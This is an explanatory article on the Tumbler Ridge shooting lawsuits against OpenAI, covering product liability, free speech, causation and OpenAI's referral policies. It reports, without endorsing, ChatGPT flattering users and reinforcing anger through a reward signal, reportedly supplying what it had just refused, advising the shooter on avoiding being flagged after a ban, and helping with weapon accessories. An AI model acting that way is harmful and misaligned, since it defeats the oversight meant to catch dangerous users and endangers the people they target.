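OpenAI could have put a stricter filter in front of the model to block every conversation about shootings. That filter would have blocked a novelist who wanted help with a murder scene, a historian asking about the 1989 massacre at Montreal's École Polytechnique, and a woman asking how to get a protection order against a former husband who had threatened to shoot her. OpenAI gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. The answer could help a thief, but refusing would leave the shopkeeper less able to prevent theft.

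Instead of defending a blanket refusal, the plaintiffs could propose a chatbot that stops writing mass-shooting stories for a user who keeps asking for them, or one that treats a reworded request as cautiously as the original. OpenAI's written rules from 2025 already partly called for this. They told models to refuse once a user had shown illicit intent, even if the models would have given the same information in another context.

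OpenAI acknowledged in a later version of its *Model Spec* (October 2025) that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the rules. In April 2026, it wrote that it works to train models to refuse requests for "instructions, tactics, or planning" that could meaningfully enable violence. That statement describes an aim and doesn't address the reports that ChatGPT sometimes gave the shooter what it had just refused.

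### Agreeable answers and memory

The plaintiffs have better public evidence for their claim that GPT-4o was too agreeable. In April 2025, about two months before banning the shooter's first account, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The company wrote that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

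Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers only 60% of the time. A program trained to predict their ratings will still learn to score agreeable answers higher, and the chatbot is then trained repeatedly to get higher scores. Unless another part of the training counteracts this, the chatbot can end up agreeing far more than 60% of the time.

Memory can make this worse. ChatGPT can store details about a user or draw on old conversations, and it adds some of that material to the model's input before it replies. If someone often talks about mass killers, the model may bring up the subject in a new conversation because it seems relevant. The user responds, and the subject becomes a larger part of the history. A friend might get worried or bored and change the subject. In its account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI acknowledged that memory could worsen excessive agreement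 in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI also admitted in its August 2025 post on users in distress that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. This helps the plaintiffs, but it isn't clear how long the shooter's individual conversations were.

These admissions do not yet amount to proof. The faulty update lasted only a few days, and nobody has shown that agreeable answers made this user more likely to kill. Some of the worst published replies may not have come from GPT-4o.

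### Is ChatGPT a product?

California's supreme court adopted strict product liability in Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), a case about a man injured by a power tool. It extended the rule to bystanders in Elmore v. American Motors (1969), so the Tumbler Ridge victims can use it even if they never opened ChatGPT. This makes the product claim attractive, because a negligence claim may fail if a court finds that OpenAI owed the victims no duty.

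But courts developed the rule for physical objects, and ChatGPT produces text. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might count as one, and ChatGPT resembles both that software and a book.

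Judges handling lawsuits over social media addiction have disagreed about how far product liability applies to the platforms. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected strict product liability for social media platforms but let negligence claims continue. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in the same federal district as Corley, assessed the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product liability claims over features such as parental controls and age checks.

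In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Judge Anne Conway took a similar approach to a chatbot. On 21 May 2025 she held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

Under Conway's approach, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would do best to attack how ChatGPT works: its memory, its tendency to agree, and its failure to stick to a refusal. But a chatbot's agreeable tone consists of words, so OpenAI could argue that a claim about tone is a claim about expression. A judge might accept that argument more readily for a comforting remark than for a memory system.

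The strict liability claim might not be available under British Columbia law. Canada's common-law provinces have no equivalent of American strict product liability, so an injured person who has no contract with the maker normally has to prove that the maker was negligent. If Corley sends the cases to Canada, or keeps them and applies British Columbia law on this point, the plaintiffs would have to argue negligent design instead.

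### Was the design defective?

California judges use two tests for a design defect, which the state's supreme court set out in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). Under one, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, a jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits.

The consumer test works for ladders and seat belts because people know roughly how safe those should be. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the court reserved the test for products about which people form such expectations through everyday experience. Most people would expect ChatGPT not to help plan a massacre, but they probably have no settled expectation about how it should respond to the fifth version of a request for a violent story. OpenAI would therefore argue for the other test.

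That could help the plaintiffs, because once they show that the design was a cause of their injuries, the risk-benefit test would require OpenAI to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury would consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product for people such as novelists and historians. OpenAI could argue that killings by its users are extremely rare, and the plaintiffs would answer that a narrower safeguard would have inconvenienced few people.

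Modisette v. Apple (2018), a case about the iPhone, is a bad precedent for the plaintiffs. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family argued that Apple should have locked the app while users were driving, and pointed out that the company had a patent on such a system. A California appeals court rejected both the negligence and the strict liability claims. It thought the link between the design and the crash was too remote.

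The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can reply that FaceTime only distracted the driver, whereas ChatGPT discussed shootings with the shooter. They would need evidence that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack.

If ChatGPT broke OpenAI's own rules, the plaintiffs could argue that this was a manufacturing defect. A product that departs from its maker's intended design can be defective regardless of how its risks compare with its benefits, as when a car leaves the factory missing a bolt. OpenAI would presumably answer that the shooter used the same model as many other people, and that its occasional failures come from the design rather than from a flaw in one copy.

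### Did the shooter's misuse excuse OpenAI?

OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT to harm people. The company relied on its terms in Raine, arguing in November 2025 that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his injuries and that he had broken its rules on age and on bypassing safeguards.

The shooter's violation of OpenAI's terms won't by itself defeat the Tumbler Ridge suits. The victims never agreed to those terms, and under California law manufacturers are expected to allow for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen violent requests, since it had built software to detect them. A California statute in force since January 2026 also bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

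But the shooter's responsibility could greatly reduce what OpenAI pays. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for losses such as pain and grief. In Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar over poor security. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker and 20% on the bar, and an appeals court upheld that division. A jury could well put most of the fault for Tumbler Ridge on the shooter. If OpenAI is found negligent, it could still have to pay all of the economic losses, including Gebala's future care.

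### Negligent entrustment

The rule against lending a car to a drunk person can also apply to selling a gun. In Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997), K-Mart had sold a rifle to a man so drunk he could barely fill in the form, and he then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's supreme court held that she could sue K-Mart.

To use this rule against OpenAI, the plaintiffs would have to extend it in two ways. The usual cases involve physical objects such as cars and guns, whereas OpenAI supplied access to an online service. The dangerous person also normally causes the injury with the thing supplied, but the shooter killed people with firearms that had no connection to OpenAI.

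They also have to show that OpenAI should have connected the second account to the user it had banned. In Flores v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car (2010), a California appeals court held that a car rental company did not have to search a customer's driving record after checking that the licence looked valid. OpenAI could argue by analogy that it had no duty to investigate every user.

The analogy is imperfect because OpenAI had the information in its own files. If the two accounts shared a phone number or payment card, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI had reason to know it was still supplying someone it had judged unsafe. A closer comparison would be a rental company that forgot to check its own blacklist, rather than an outside database.

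Judge Harold Kahn's order in the stalking case won't help the plaintiffs much, because it gives little guidance on whether a company must pay for past harm. According to Bloomberg Government, the order kept the man's account locked only until a hearing on 6 May, to protect a woman who said she was in immediate danger.

### Aiding and abetting

California's courts hold a defendant liable for aiding and abetting only if it knew about the specific wrong being committed. In Casey v. U.S. Bank (2005), an appeals court held that it wasn't enough for a bank to know its customers were doing something wrong. By that standard, an employee who feared the shooter might one day hurt someone would probably not have known enough.

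The U.S. Supreme Court took a similarly strict view in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their platforms. The justices ruled unanimously for the companies because the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The case concerned a federal terrorism law, but the court based its reasoning on the ordinary law of aiding and abetting.

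ChatGPT did more than those platforms, since it wrote individual answers to the shooter's requests. That could meet the requirement of substantial help if she used any of the answers, but it wouldn't show that a person at OpenAI knew what she was planning.

### The free-speech defence

OpenAI's main defence to the design claims is the First Amendment. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are its own speech, or that users have a right to receive them. American law protects much violent expression. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, even though players take part in the violence.

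James v. Meow Media (2002) is a close precedent. In 1997 a 14-year-old killed three pupils in a school shooting in Paducah, Kentucky, and their parents sued the makers of video games, a film and websites he had used. The federal appeals court for the region threw out the case, holding that the companies could not have foreseen the killings and that the ideas in games and films were not products. It was also reluctant to make companies pay for the effects of protected speech.

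The First Amendment does not always protect detailed instructions for a crime. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the publisher of a manual for contract killers could be liable to the families of three people murdered by a man who had followed it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it can point to the times ChatGPT refused. Still, under Rice, the withheld chats on weapons and explosives could matter more than the violent stories.

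In Garcia, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could raise its users' right to receive speech as a defence, but she wasn't prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Other judges may disagree, since the output consists of sentences that people read and discuss. Even if a court treats the output as speech, it could still allow a claim about something else, such as OpenAI's failure to connect two accounts.

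### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 U.S. law, keeps courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If one Facebook user threatens another in a post, the law generally protects Facebook from a lawsuit over it. The protection does not cover information that the company helped create.

OpenAI has a weak claim to this protection because ChatGPT composes its own answers. The company could argue that the answers derive from training text and users' prompts, which came from other people, but ChatGPT does much more than pass that material on. When the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested, in a remark that isn't binding, that the law would not protect text an AI generates.

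Two Ninth Circuit decisions further weaken the defence in San Francisco. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged fatal reckless driving, because their claim concerned Snap's own design. In Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), it held that Section 230 did not bar a woman's claim that a modelling website knew rapists were using it and failed to warn her. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can cite Lemmon for their design claims and Internet Brands for their claim over OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

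Section 230 was not among the reported arguments in OpenAI's November motion, and Character Technologies didn't rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

### What judges have decided in other chatbot cases

The largest group of related cases is in state court in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court system assigned a trial judge. Raine is one of the 12, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

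Only five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination involved a death, although MLex's headline describes the litigation as wrongful-death suits. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the common allegations are that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to hurt themselves.

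Murphy found that the suits raised common questions and were complex enough to handle together, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which supports the plaintiffs. He did not rule that ChatGPT is a product, although the proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

| Case | Court and date | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | U.S. District Court, Orlando, 21 May 2025 | Product claims about the app's design could proceed, and the judge would not yet call its output speech |
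| Raine v. OpenAI and 11 others | San Francisco Superior Court, 3 February 2026 | The cases should proceed together |
| Doe v. OpenAI, the stalking case | San Francisco Superior Court, 13 April 2026 | OpenAI had to keep the man's account locked for the time being |
| The federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg | U.S. District Court, San Francisco, April 2026 | The suit could continue alongside a similar one in state court |

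Of these rulings, only Garcia addresses whether a chatbot is a product. Conway issued that ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the case later settled, so no jury considered whether Character.AI was defective.

The state case over Soelberg may become more relevant to Tumbler Ridge than Raine, because it also involves a ChatGPT user who killed someone else. His mother's estate says ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". The suit later joined the coordinated cases, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

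Corley would not have to follow a trial judge's ruling in any of these cases. She has to apply California law as she expects the state's supreme court would, so a decision from a state appeals court would carry more weight. She can't put the question to the state supreme court herself, because California accepts such requests from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial judges. If the Tumbler Ridge cases reached the Ninth Circuit on appeal, it could make the request.

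## Would a warning or a refusal have prevented the attack?

A call to the RCMP in June 2025 might have prevented the attack, and was more likely to do so than a stricter chatbot. The police already knew the shooter, had legal ways to remove guns from her home, and would have had eight months to use them. If ChatGPT had refused all her violent requests, she would still have had guns, recordings of earlier massacres and, the FBI alleges, a human accomplice who talked to her every day. But the evidence published so far does not show that either a call to the police or a stricter chatbot would probably have saved the victims.

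### What the police and hospitals already knew

Police went to the shooter's home in 2023 after a fire, Mother Jones reported. She wrote on Reddit that she had burned the house down, while the FBI says she set fire to her room. She spent time in psychiatric institutions twice, the second time after the fire, according to court documents cited in ABC News' *Washington state man charged with helping Canadian mass shooter plan for attack* (2026). Officers also apprehended her under the province's Mental Health Act and took her to hospital for assessment, DW reported.

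Police had seized guns from the family home "a couple of years ago" and returned them after a successful court petition, according to Global News (2026). The court's reasons are not publicly known. Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP firearms specialist, suggested in CKPGToday's *A warning unheeded* (2026) that mistakes over seizures and court deadlines can put guns back in homes where they don't belong. When Canadian police seize guns for safety reasons without charging anyone, they have 30 days to ask a court for permission to keep them, and they normally have to return the guns if they miss that deadline. No published record shows whether police missed the deadline in this case.

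The RCMP has said that these guns were not used in the attack, though this is disputed for the rifle. Either way, the family had guns before OpenAI reviewed the account. CJME reported that the shooter's mother posted a photograph in August 2024 of about half a dozen long guns in a cabinet. It isn't known whether the shooter used any of them.

Hundreds of pages of police documents became public in the summer of 2026. In one, Constable Jonathan Paquin swore that the shooter "had mental health problems and was fascinated by firearms", according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. He wrote this after the attack, to obtain a search warrant, so it doesn't show what any one officer knew in June 2025. The RCMP blacked out most of the rest, including 80 witness statements.

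### If OpenAI had called the RCMP

OpenAI could have told the RCMP who held the account and that she had spent several days describing gun violence. This would have been weak evidence to someone who knew nothing else about her, but much more worrying to an officer who looked up her name and found records of a fire, hospital stays and a gun seizure.

Writing violent scenarios to a chatbot is probably not a crime in Canada, so the police could not have arrested the shooter just for that. But even without a crime, British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets an officer take a person to a doctor if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. The officer can rely on information from someone else, such as OpenAI. A hospital can hold a patient for up to 48 hours with one doctor's certificate and for up to a month with a second, and doctors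 can renew the month-long hold. The shooter, who was 17 or 18, might well have gone home the same day if she had been calm and said she was writing fiction.

Canadian police can also get a warrant to seize guns when it is unsafe for someone to have them, even if nobody has broken the law. Under the country's "red flag" law, anyone can ask a judge for an emergency order barring a dangerous person from having guns. These powers would have been harder to use if the guns belonged to another member of the household, especially after a court had already returned some. But officers would have had new evidence, and they could also have asked the mother to store the guns elsewhere, which requires no legal power.

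The timing of such a visit would have mattered a lot. The FBI's complaint alleges that about six months before the attack, the shooter told James Cody Bryant, the American charged with conspiring with her, that she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and was hiding them in her room (*New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting*, The Canadian Press, 2026). If she took the guns around the time she told him, most of them were still in the safe when OpenAI banned her in June, and moving them that month could have kept them from her. From August onwards, a search of her bedroom might have found the guns and the messages to Bryant.

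A brief conversation with police at the door in June might have achieved nothing, because the shooter may not yet have had a plan for them to discover. The earliest messages about a planned attack that journalists have quoted from the complaint date from August 2025. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports that in these messages she discussed possible targets and wanted to surpass the death toll of the 1989 École Polytechnique massacre. The strongest argument for a warning therefore assumes that officers or mental-health workers would have come back in the autumn, and it is uncertain whether a small-town detachment would have done that.

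Police and other agencies have received better warnings than this one and failed to act. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI that Nikolas Cruz had guns and wanted to kill people, and that she feared he would attack a school. The FBI never passed the tip to its Miami office. Less than six weeks later, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

Canadian police have also acted quickly on information from elsewhere. In July 2025, police in Louisville, Kentucky, learned of alleged school-shooting threats by a 15-year-old on Discord, a messaging platform. They found that the teenager was in regular contact with someone in Canada, who turned out to be a pupil in Sooke, British Columbia, according to the RCMP's *Alleged threats of school shooting* (2026). Energeticcity.ca reported that Louisville police contacted the RCMP in March 2026 and that officers arrested the pupil before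 the end of the month.

The Sooke case shows what the RCMP can do with a tip, but police were more likely to act in that case than on a warning about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The arrest came weeks after the Tumbler Ridge attack, when officers across the province would have taken a school threat seriously. Police also had evidence of two people discussing an attack with each other, which can itself be a crime. So did police in Thunder Bay, Ontario, who worked with the FBI and Interpol to arrest a 13-year-old for allegedly conspiring with someone abroad, according to NetNewsLedger's *School Threat Disrupted*. OpenAI's reviewers had only one person's writings. Nobody knows whether either Canadian youth would have attacked anyone.

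In March, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest that may get closer to an answer. A jury of five to seven people will consider the nine deaths, including the shooter's. The BC Coroners Service (2026) said it would announce details of the timing after its investigation. The inquest will examine how remote communities support people in crisis and how AI companies and online platforms share information with the police, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *Chief coroner declares inquest, though details are still scarce*. It won't settle the lawsuits. "We are not a fault-finding process," Baidwan said in CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge, B.C*.

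The police may know more than they have published. The RCMP (2026) said in October that it had withheld details to protect the investigation, and that this did not mean it "had not determined some of these answers". By then, investigators had reviewed more than 90 interviews.

### If ChatGPT had refused every violent request

A refusal could have changed what the shooter knew how to do, or how much she wanted to do it. For most of the published chats, it seems a refusal would have changed her knowledge little. She learned little from the violent stories, and the comments on shotguns were about a different type of weapon from the main one she used at the school. She had also been a pupil there, so she hardly needed help with its daily routine.

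The help with the home-made gun part is more serious. The magazine's November report also alleged that ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, according to Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*. The FBI says she described several gun accessories to Bryant, at least one of them 3D-printed, and that by Bryant's account she "ended up using some of these same items" in the attack. If the part ChatGPT helped her with was one of them, the plaintiffs could connect a particular reply to the shooting. They would still have to show that the part affected who was killed or injured.

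A chatbot that refused only violent requests might still have helped with the gun part, because the quoted messages about it do not mention hurting anyone. To prevent that exchange, ChatGPT would have had to refuse help with gun parts in general or take into account what else the user had been writing about.

The role of the explosives is harder to assess while the chats about them remain sealed. The FBI alleges that the shooter lit and threw a crude device inside the school and that it left blast marks. No published account attributes a death to it. Even if ChatGPT helped her make the device, a refusal to discuss explosives would probably not have saved the people she shot.

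The shooter had other sources. Bryant allegedly told investigators that she watched recordings of livestreamed mass shootings to learn from them. *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (Shen, 2026) reported the allegation that she and Bryant spent months on Discord discussing tactics, locations and weapons. Discord reported the conversations only after the attack. In these discussions, Bryant knew the purpose of her questions, which she often did not state to ChatGPT.

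A user whom ChatGPT refused could probably have found a more compliant chatbot within minutes. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots by posing as users planning violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Eight helped in more than half of their responses. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, while Perplexity helped every time. The test did not measure whether the answers gave an attacker anything that a search engine would not.

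Encouragement is harder to replace with a web search. Search results do not praise the user or continue a fantasy in the first person. A threat-assessment specialist with psychiatric training told Mother Jones that getting technical information from a chatbot also gives insecure people "a feeling of power". In the same article, another leading practitioner cautioned that individual cases do not prove that chatbots alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences.

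One of those influences on the shooter was allegedly a person. In December 2025, she asked Bryant whether she would have fans after a mass murder. "I think you definitely would," Bryant replied, according to Holliday. The shooter did gain fans. Herberhold found that members of the online fandom around mass killers began making admiring videos of her immediately after the attack. She could have found this kind of approval without ChatGPT, from people whose admiration she may have valued more.

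A blanket refusal might also have had a drawback, because a chatbot that ended every violent conversation at once would have had fewer chances to discourage her. ChatGPT reportedly tried to do so in more than 2,000 messages, though they did not stop her.

After OpenAI banned her first account, ChatGPT reportedly advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged again. That advice may have mattered more than the violent stories, though it taught her nothing about weapons. A refusal would have helped mainly by making a warning more likely, because OpenAI's software might then have flagged her second account in the autumn, when she was hiding guns and discussing targets. A reviewer could have called the police at a point when a search would have found much more.

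### Florida, Finland and Las Vegas

For three attacks in 2025, investigators or journalists obtained records of what the attacker, or the man accused of the attack, had asked a chatbot. These records give some idea of what chatbots contribute to attacks.

The Florida State University shooting in April is the case in which the use of ChatGPT came closest in time to the attack. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about the shotgun's safety three minutes before he allegedly opened fire. ChatGPT explained what to do and offered to tailor the answer to another model, according to the television station WCTV, which Mother Jones quoted. Two people were killed and six were injured.

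A gun manual contains the same information, but someone standing outside a building with a weapon he cannot operate may not have time to look for one. A refusal could at least have delayed him. It may not have prevented the deaths, because he also had a handgun, and police said soon after the attack that they did not know whether he had fired the shotgun.

In May, a 16-year-old boy in Finland stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school, all of whom survived. According to a CNN report based on court documents, which Mother Jones summarised, he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months and made hundreds of queries, some about methods of attack, hiding evidence and mass killings. Security Management cites an analysis that he used a chatbot to refine his manifesto and plan. A knife attack requires little technical knowledge, so the chatbot probably helped him more to organise and justify the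 attack than to learn any particular skill. The planning took months, so OpenAI also had time in which it might have noticed him.

The Las Vegas bomber, an experienced soldier, asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding surveillance. OpenAI said that the answers were already public online and that ChatGPT had included warnings against illegal activity. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. ChatGPT may have saved him time, but he asked those questions five days before the attack, so he had time to find the answers elsewhere.

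These records show that ChatGPT gave useful information to people who were preparing attacks, but not that any of the three would have given up if it had refused. They are also a poor sample for judging refusals, because they come from investigations of attacks, and a person who gave up after a chatbot refused would not have committed one.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

In California, plaintiffs must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing their harm. The conduct must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it does not have to be the only cause or the main one. It usually does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. The plaintiffs therefore have to persuade a jury that proper conduct by OpenAI would, more likely than not, have prevented the attack or their own injuries.

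Proving that a warning would have prevented the attack could be difficult even if Judge Corley rules that OpenAI had a duty to warn. In Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400 (2001), unidentified men attacked a delivery worker at a large apartment complex. She argued that working gates and daytime guards would have prevented the attack. California's supreme court rejected her claim because she could not show that better security would have kept her attackers out.

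The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs know who the attacker was, which gives them an advantage over the plaintiff in Saelzler. But their argument depends on a chain of decisions by other people. As an invented example, suppose the RCMP had a 90% chance of matching OpenAI's report to the shooter's file, an 80% chance of then visiting her, and a 50% chance of getting the guns out of her reach or getting her into treatment, and that this had a 60% chance of stopping her for good. Multiplied together, these figures give about a 22% chance of preventing the attack. For four equally likely steps to give an even chance, each would have to be about 84% likely.

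A 22% chance of saving eight lives would be an excellent reason to warn the police, but it would not be enough to win damages. In Dumas v. Cooney (1991), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, a California appeals court refused to compensate for the loss of a less-than-even chance of survival. Moving the cases to British Columbia would not help the plaintiffs much, since the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in Clements v. Clements (2012) that plaintiffs there must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's negligence.

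The best evidence would come from the officers who had dealt with the shooter. If they testified that such a report would have led them to search the house again, or that provincial policy required a follow-up, the plaintiffs' odds would be much better than in the example. If they said they would only have added a note to her file, the negligence claim could well fail.

OpenAI can also argue that the shooter's own decision to kill was a superseding cause, meaning an event that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm. In California, someone else's crime generally does not break the chain if it was reasonably foreseeable, particularly if it was the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. This makes the argument weak against the failure-to-warn claim. If OpenAI should have called the police to prevent a possible shooting, it can hardly argue that a shooting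 was unforeseeable.

Even if the shooter's requests were foreseeable, the plaintiffs in the product claim must first connect ChatGPT's replies to the attack, which is a harder problem than her own choice to carry it out. The gun part is their most promising connection. To argue that ChatGPT encouraged her, they might borrow from Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois (1997), in which California's Supreme Court let a family prove causation by showing that exposure to a company's asbestos had substantially added to the risk of cancer, without tracing the disease to particular fibres. A court would have to extend that reasoning a long way to cover thousands of chat messages. Doctors have measured the effects of asbestos on people, but no comparable research exists on violent conversations with a chatbot.

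Bryant could be an important witness on this point, having allegedly spoken to the shooter every day for the last six months of the shooter's life. Bryant told investigators that the shooter often talked about killing her family and others because she felt mistreated, and that she became much angrier and more suicidal. The plaintiffs could ask whether the shooter ever mentioned ChatGPT's answers. But Bryant can refuse to testify while the criminal case is open. The allegations could also help OpenAI, because a jury that believes them could assign part of the fault to Bryant.

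## What has OpenAI changed, and do its safeguards hold?

OpenAI says it has loosened its criteria for calling the police, and it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. It has also announced stricter limits on what ChatGPT will say about weapons and past attacks. OpenAI has published very little about its referrals, so it is hard to judge whether these changes work. In late 2025 and again in spring 2026, outside testers got ChatGPT to help with simulated attacks, but both tests came before OpenAI announced the strictest limits.

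### What OpenAI has announced

- **26 February:** In her letter to the Canadian government, O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and brought in mental-health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and more help for users in finding local helplines.
- **5 March:** Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, said that Altman had agreed to several further steps, according to AInauten's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. One was to include Canadian experts in mental health and law in the office that assesses threats.
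- **28 April:** In its post on community safety, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had become better at noticing warning signs that build up over a long conversation. It also promised a feature that would let adults name someone for OpenAI to notify if they might need support.
- **July:** OpenAI began alerting parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.
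- **18 August:** The company launched a version for teenagers, as ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported.
- **30 October:** OpenAI announced new limits on answers about weapons and past attacks, and promised a public safety report every six months.

Altman's apology in April added little to this list. 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman Apologizes to British Columbia Community* quotes him telling the town that he still intended to look for ways to stop such attacks, as he had promised its mayor and David Eby. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the specific policy commitments had come in O'Leary's letter. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

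### How the new referral criteria differ from the old

The wording of OpenAI's test for calling the police has barely changed. In June 2025 the company asked whether a case showed a credible and imminent risk, and in April 2026 it still referred to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the evidence reviewers need has changed. They apparently used to look for a target, a means and a time, whereas now OpenAI may call the police even if the user mentions none of these.

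This explains how O'Leary could write that OpenAI would refer the shooter's first account today, although nothing published shows that its messages named a target or a date. She did not say what in the account would now persuade a reviewer to refer it.

O'Leary wrote that a user who leaves out the details may still present a "potential risk of imminent violence". On that reading, a reviewer only has to believe that an attack might be about to happen. This much looser test could cover many people who are angry or writing fiction, so OpenAI has to rely more on the judgement of its reviewers and the experts who advise them.

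OpenAI does not explain in either the letter or the April post who makes the final decision. That is a serious omission because the plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators already wanted to call the RCMP in June 2025 and executives overruled them. If the plaintiffs are right, looser criteria would make overruling investigators harder to defend but would not prevent it. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told NPR that the case demonstrated the "moral hazard that comes with centralizing authority over safety" at OpenAI.

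O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago". By her account, then, the work began before the shooting, though some reports presented the change as a response to it. SOFX, for example, wrote that OpenAI had "since voluntarily lowered" its threshold. If the looser criteria were in force before the attack on 10 February, OpenAI could have used them to re-examine accounts it had recently banned for violence, including the shooter's, but O'Leary doesn't mention such a review in her letter.

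A federal rule keeps safety improvements that a defendant makes after an injury out of a negligence case. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, the plaintiffs can argue that the rule does not apply and that a jury should hear about the change.

### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

When British Columbia sued in September, Niki Sharma said OpenAI had not taken meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors, families and the town, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was "continuing to advance our ongoing safety work".

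| Promise in the February letter | Public evidence by early December |
|---|---|
| Looser criteria for referrals | OpenAI says it uses them, and it has published one quarterly total |
| A direct contact for Canadian police | The Next Web reported in April that OpenAI had set one up with the RCMP |
| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI has published no figures |
| Openness about its reports to the police | The quarterly total has no breakdown, and a fuller report is due in early 2027 |
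| Help in finding local support | OpenAI told NPR in April that it had improved this |

So saying that OpenAI delivered nothing goes too far, and Sharma was speaking before the October announcement. Her criticism is most convincing about OpenAI's failure to keep banned users from returning, which let the shooter keep using ChatGPT until the day of the attack. OpenAI could publish how many returning users it catches without revealing how it catches them.

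The families also make the broader claim that OpenAI knew about earlier attacks by ChatGPT users and did nothing about the risk. OpenAI has confirmed part of this. According to Mother Jones, the company said that in late April 2025 it found an account it believed belonged to the Florida State University suspect and gave the information to the police. Its staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account only weeks later. But the claim that OpenAI did nothing is exaggerated, because it had built its alert system after the Las Vegas bombing, and its software flagged the shooter.

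In May, The Wall Street Journal reported another case, which Mother Jones summarised. A Texas teenager spent hours asking ChatGPT for scenarios about attacking his school, including which victims he would meet and when he would start shooting. OpenAI's leaders chose not to contact the authorities. The company knows of no violence by him since. It is unclear whether they decided this before or after OpenAI loosened its referral criteria. If OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, it seems it should refer this one too.

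### More than 200 referrals

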